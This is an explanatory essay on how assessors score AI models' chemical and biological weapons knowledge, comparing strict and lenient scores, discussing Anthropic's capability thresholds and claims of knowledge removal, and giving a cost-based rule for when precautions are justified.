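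An answer can be useful without being reliable. Suppose a researcher has 50 possible explanations for a failed experiment and a model correctly narrows them to five. Each of the five has a 20% chance of being right on average, so none would count as reliable knowledge, but the researcher has 90% fewer explanations to test.

In laboratory work, as in other practical tasks, a guess is worth more to a user who can check it. But laboratory checks are slower and more expensive than software tests, and a failed experiment may not show which step was wrong. Users also differ in their ability to check. In Anthropic's tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others repeated the errors in later steps.

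Assessors have a reason to report both a strict and a lenient score. The strict score counts only answers that stay correct when the options are reordered and don't depend on cues, which makes it a better guide to how much a model could help a novice. For judging how useful the model would be to an expert, the lenient score is better because it also gives credit for partial knowledge.

Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons make a similar distinction. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and the second covers models that could replace scarce, world-class expertise for a well-resourced team. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross the second threshold, partly because it is poorly calibrated and tends to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. This reasoning is weaker for teams that already have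 considerable expertise, since they can check more of the model's suggestions.

The cautious choice of score also depends on the claim. Counting only the questions a model gets right in all 24 orders sets a high bar for showing that it has knowledge, and therefore a low bar for showing that a developer has removed it. For example, gemma-2b-it gets 172 questions right in all 24 orders. If it got each of them right in only 20 orders, the strict count would fall to zero, although the model would still answer those questions correctly 83% of the time. To support a claim of removal, an assessor needs a test that can detect weak traces of knowledge.

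The costs of the two possible mistakes are usually unequal. Suppose that missing a real hazard costs $R$ times as much as adding an unnecessary safeguard. If $p$ is the probability that the hazard is real, the safeguard is worth adding when $pR > 1-p$, or

$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If missing a hazard is 99 times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution, a 1% probability of the hazard is enough to justify the precaution. Anthropic takes a similar approach to its threshold for novices. It applies the corresponding protections even though it finds it difficult to be fully confident that a model has crossed the threshold. An ambiguous score can likewise justify a precaution even when it is too weak to establish that the model has hazardous knowledge.
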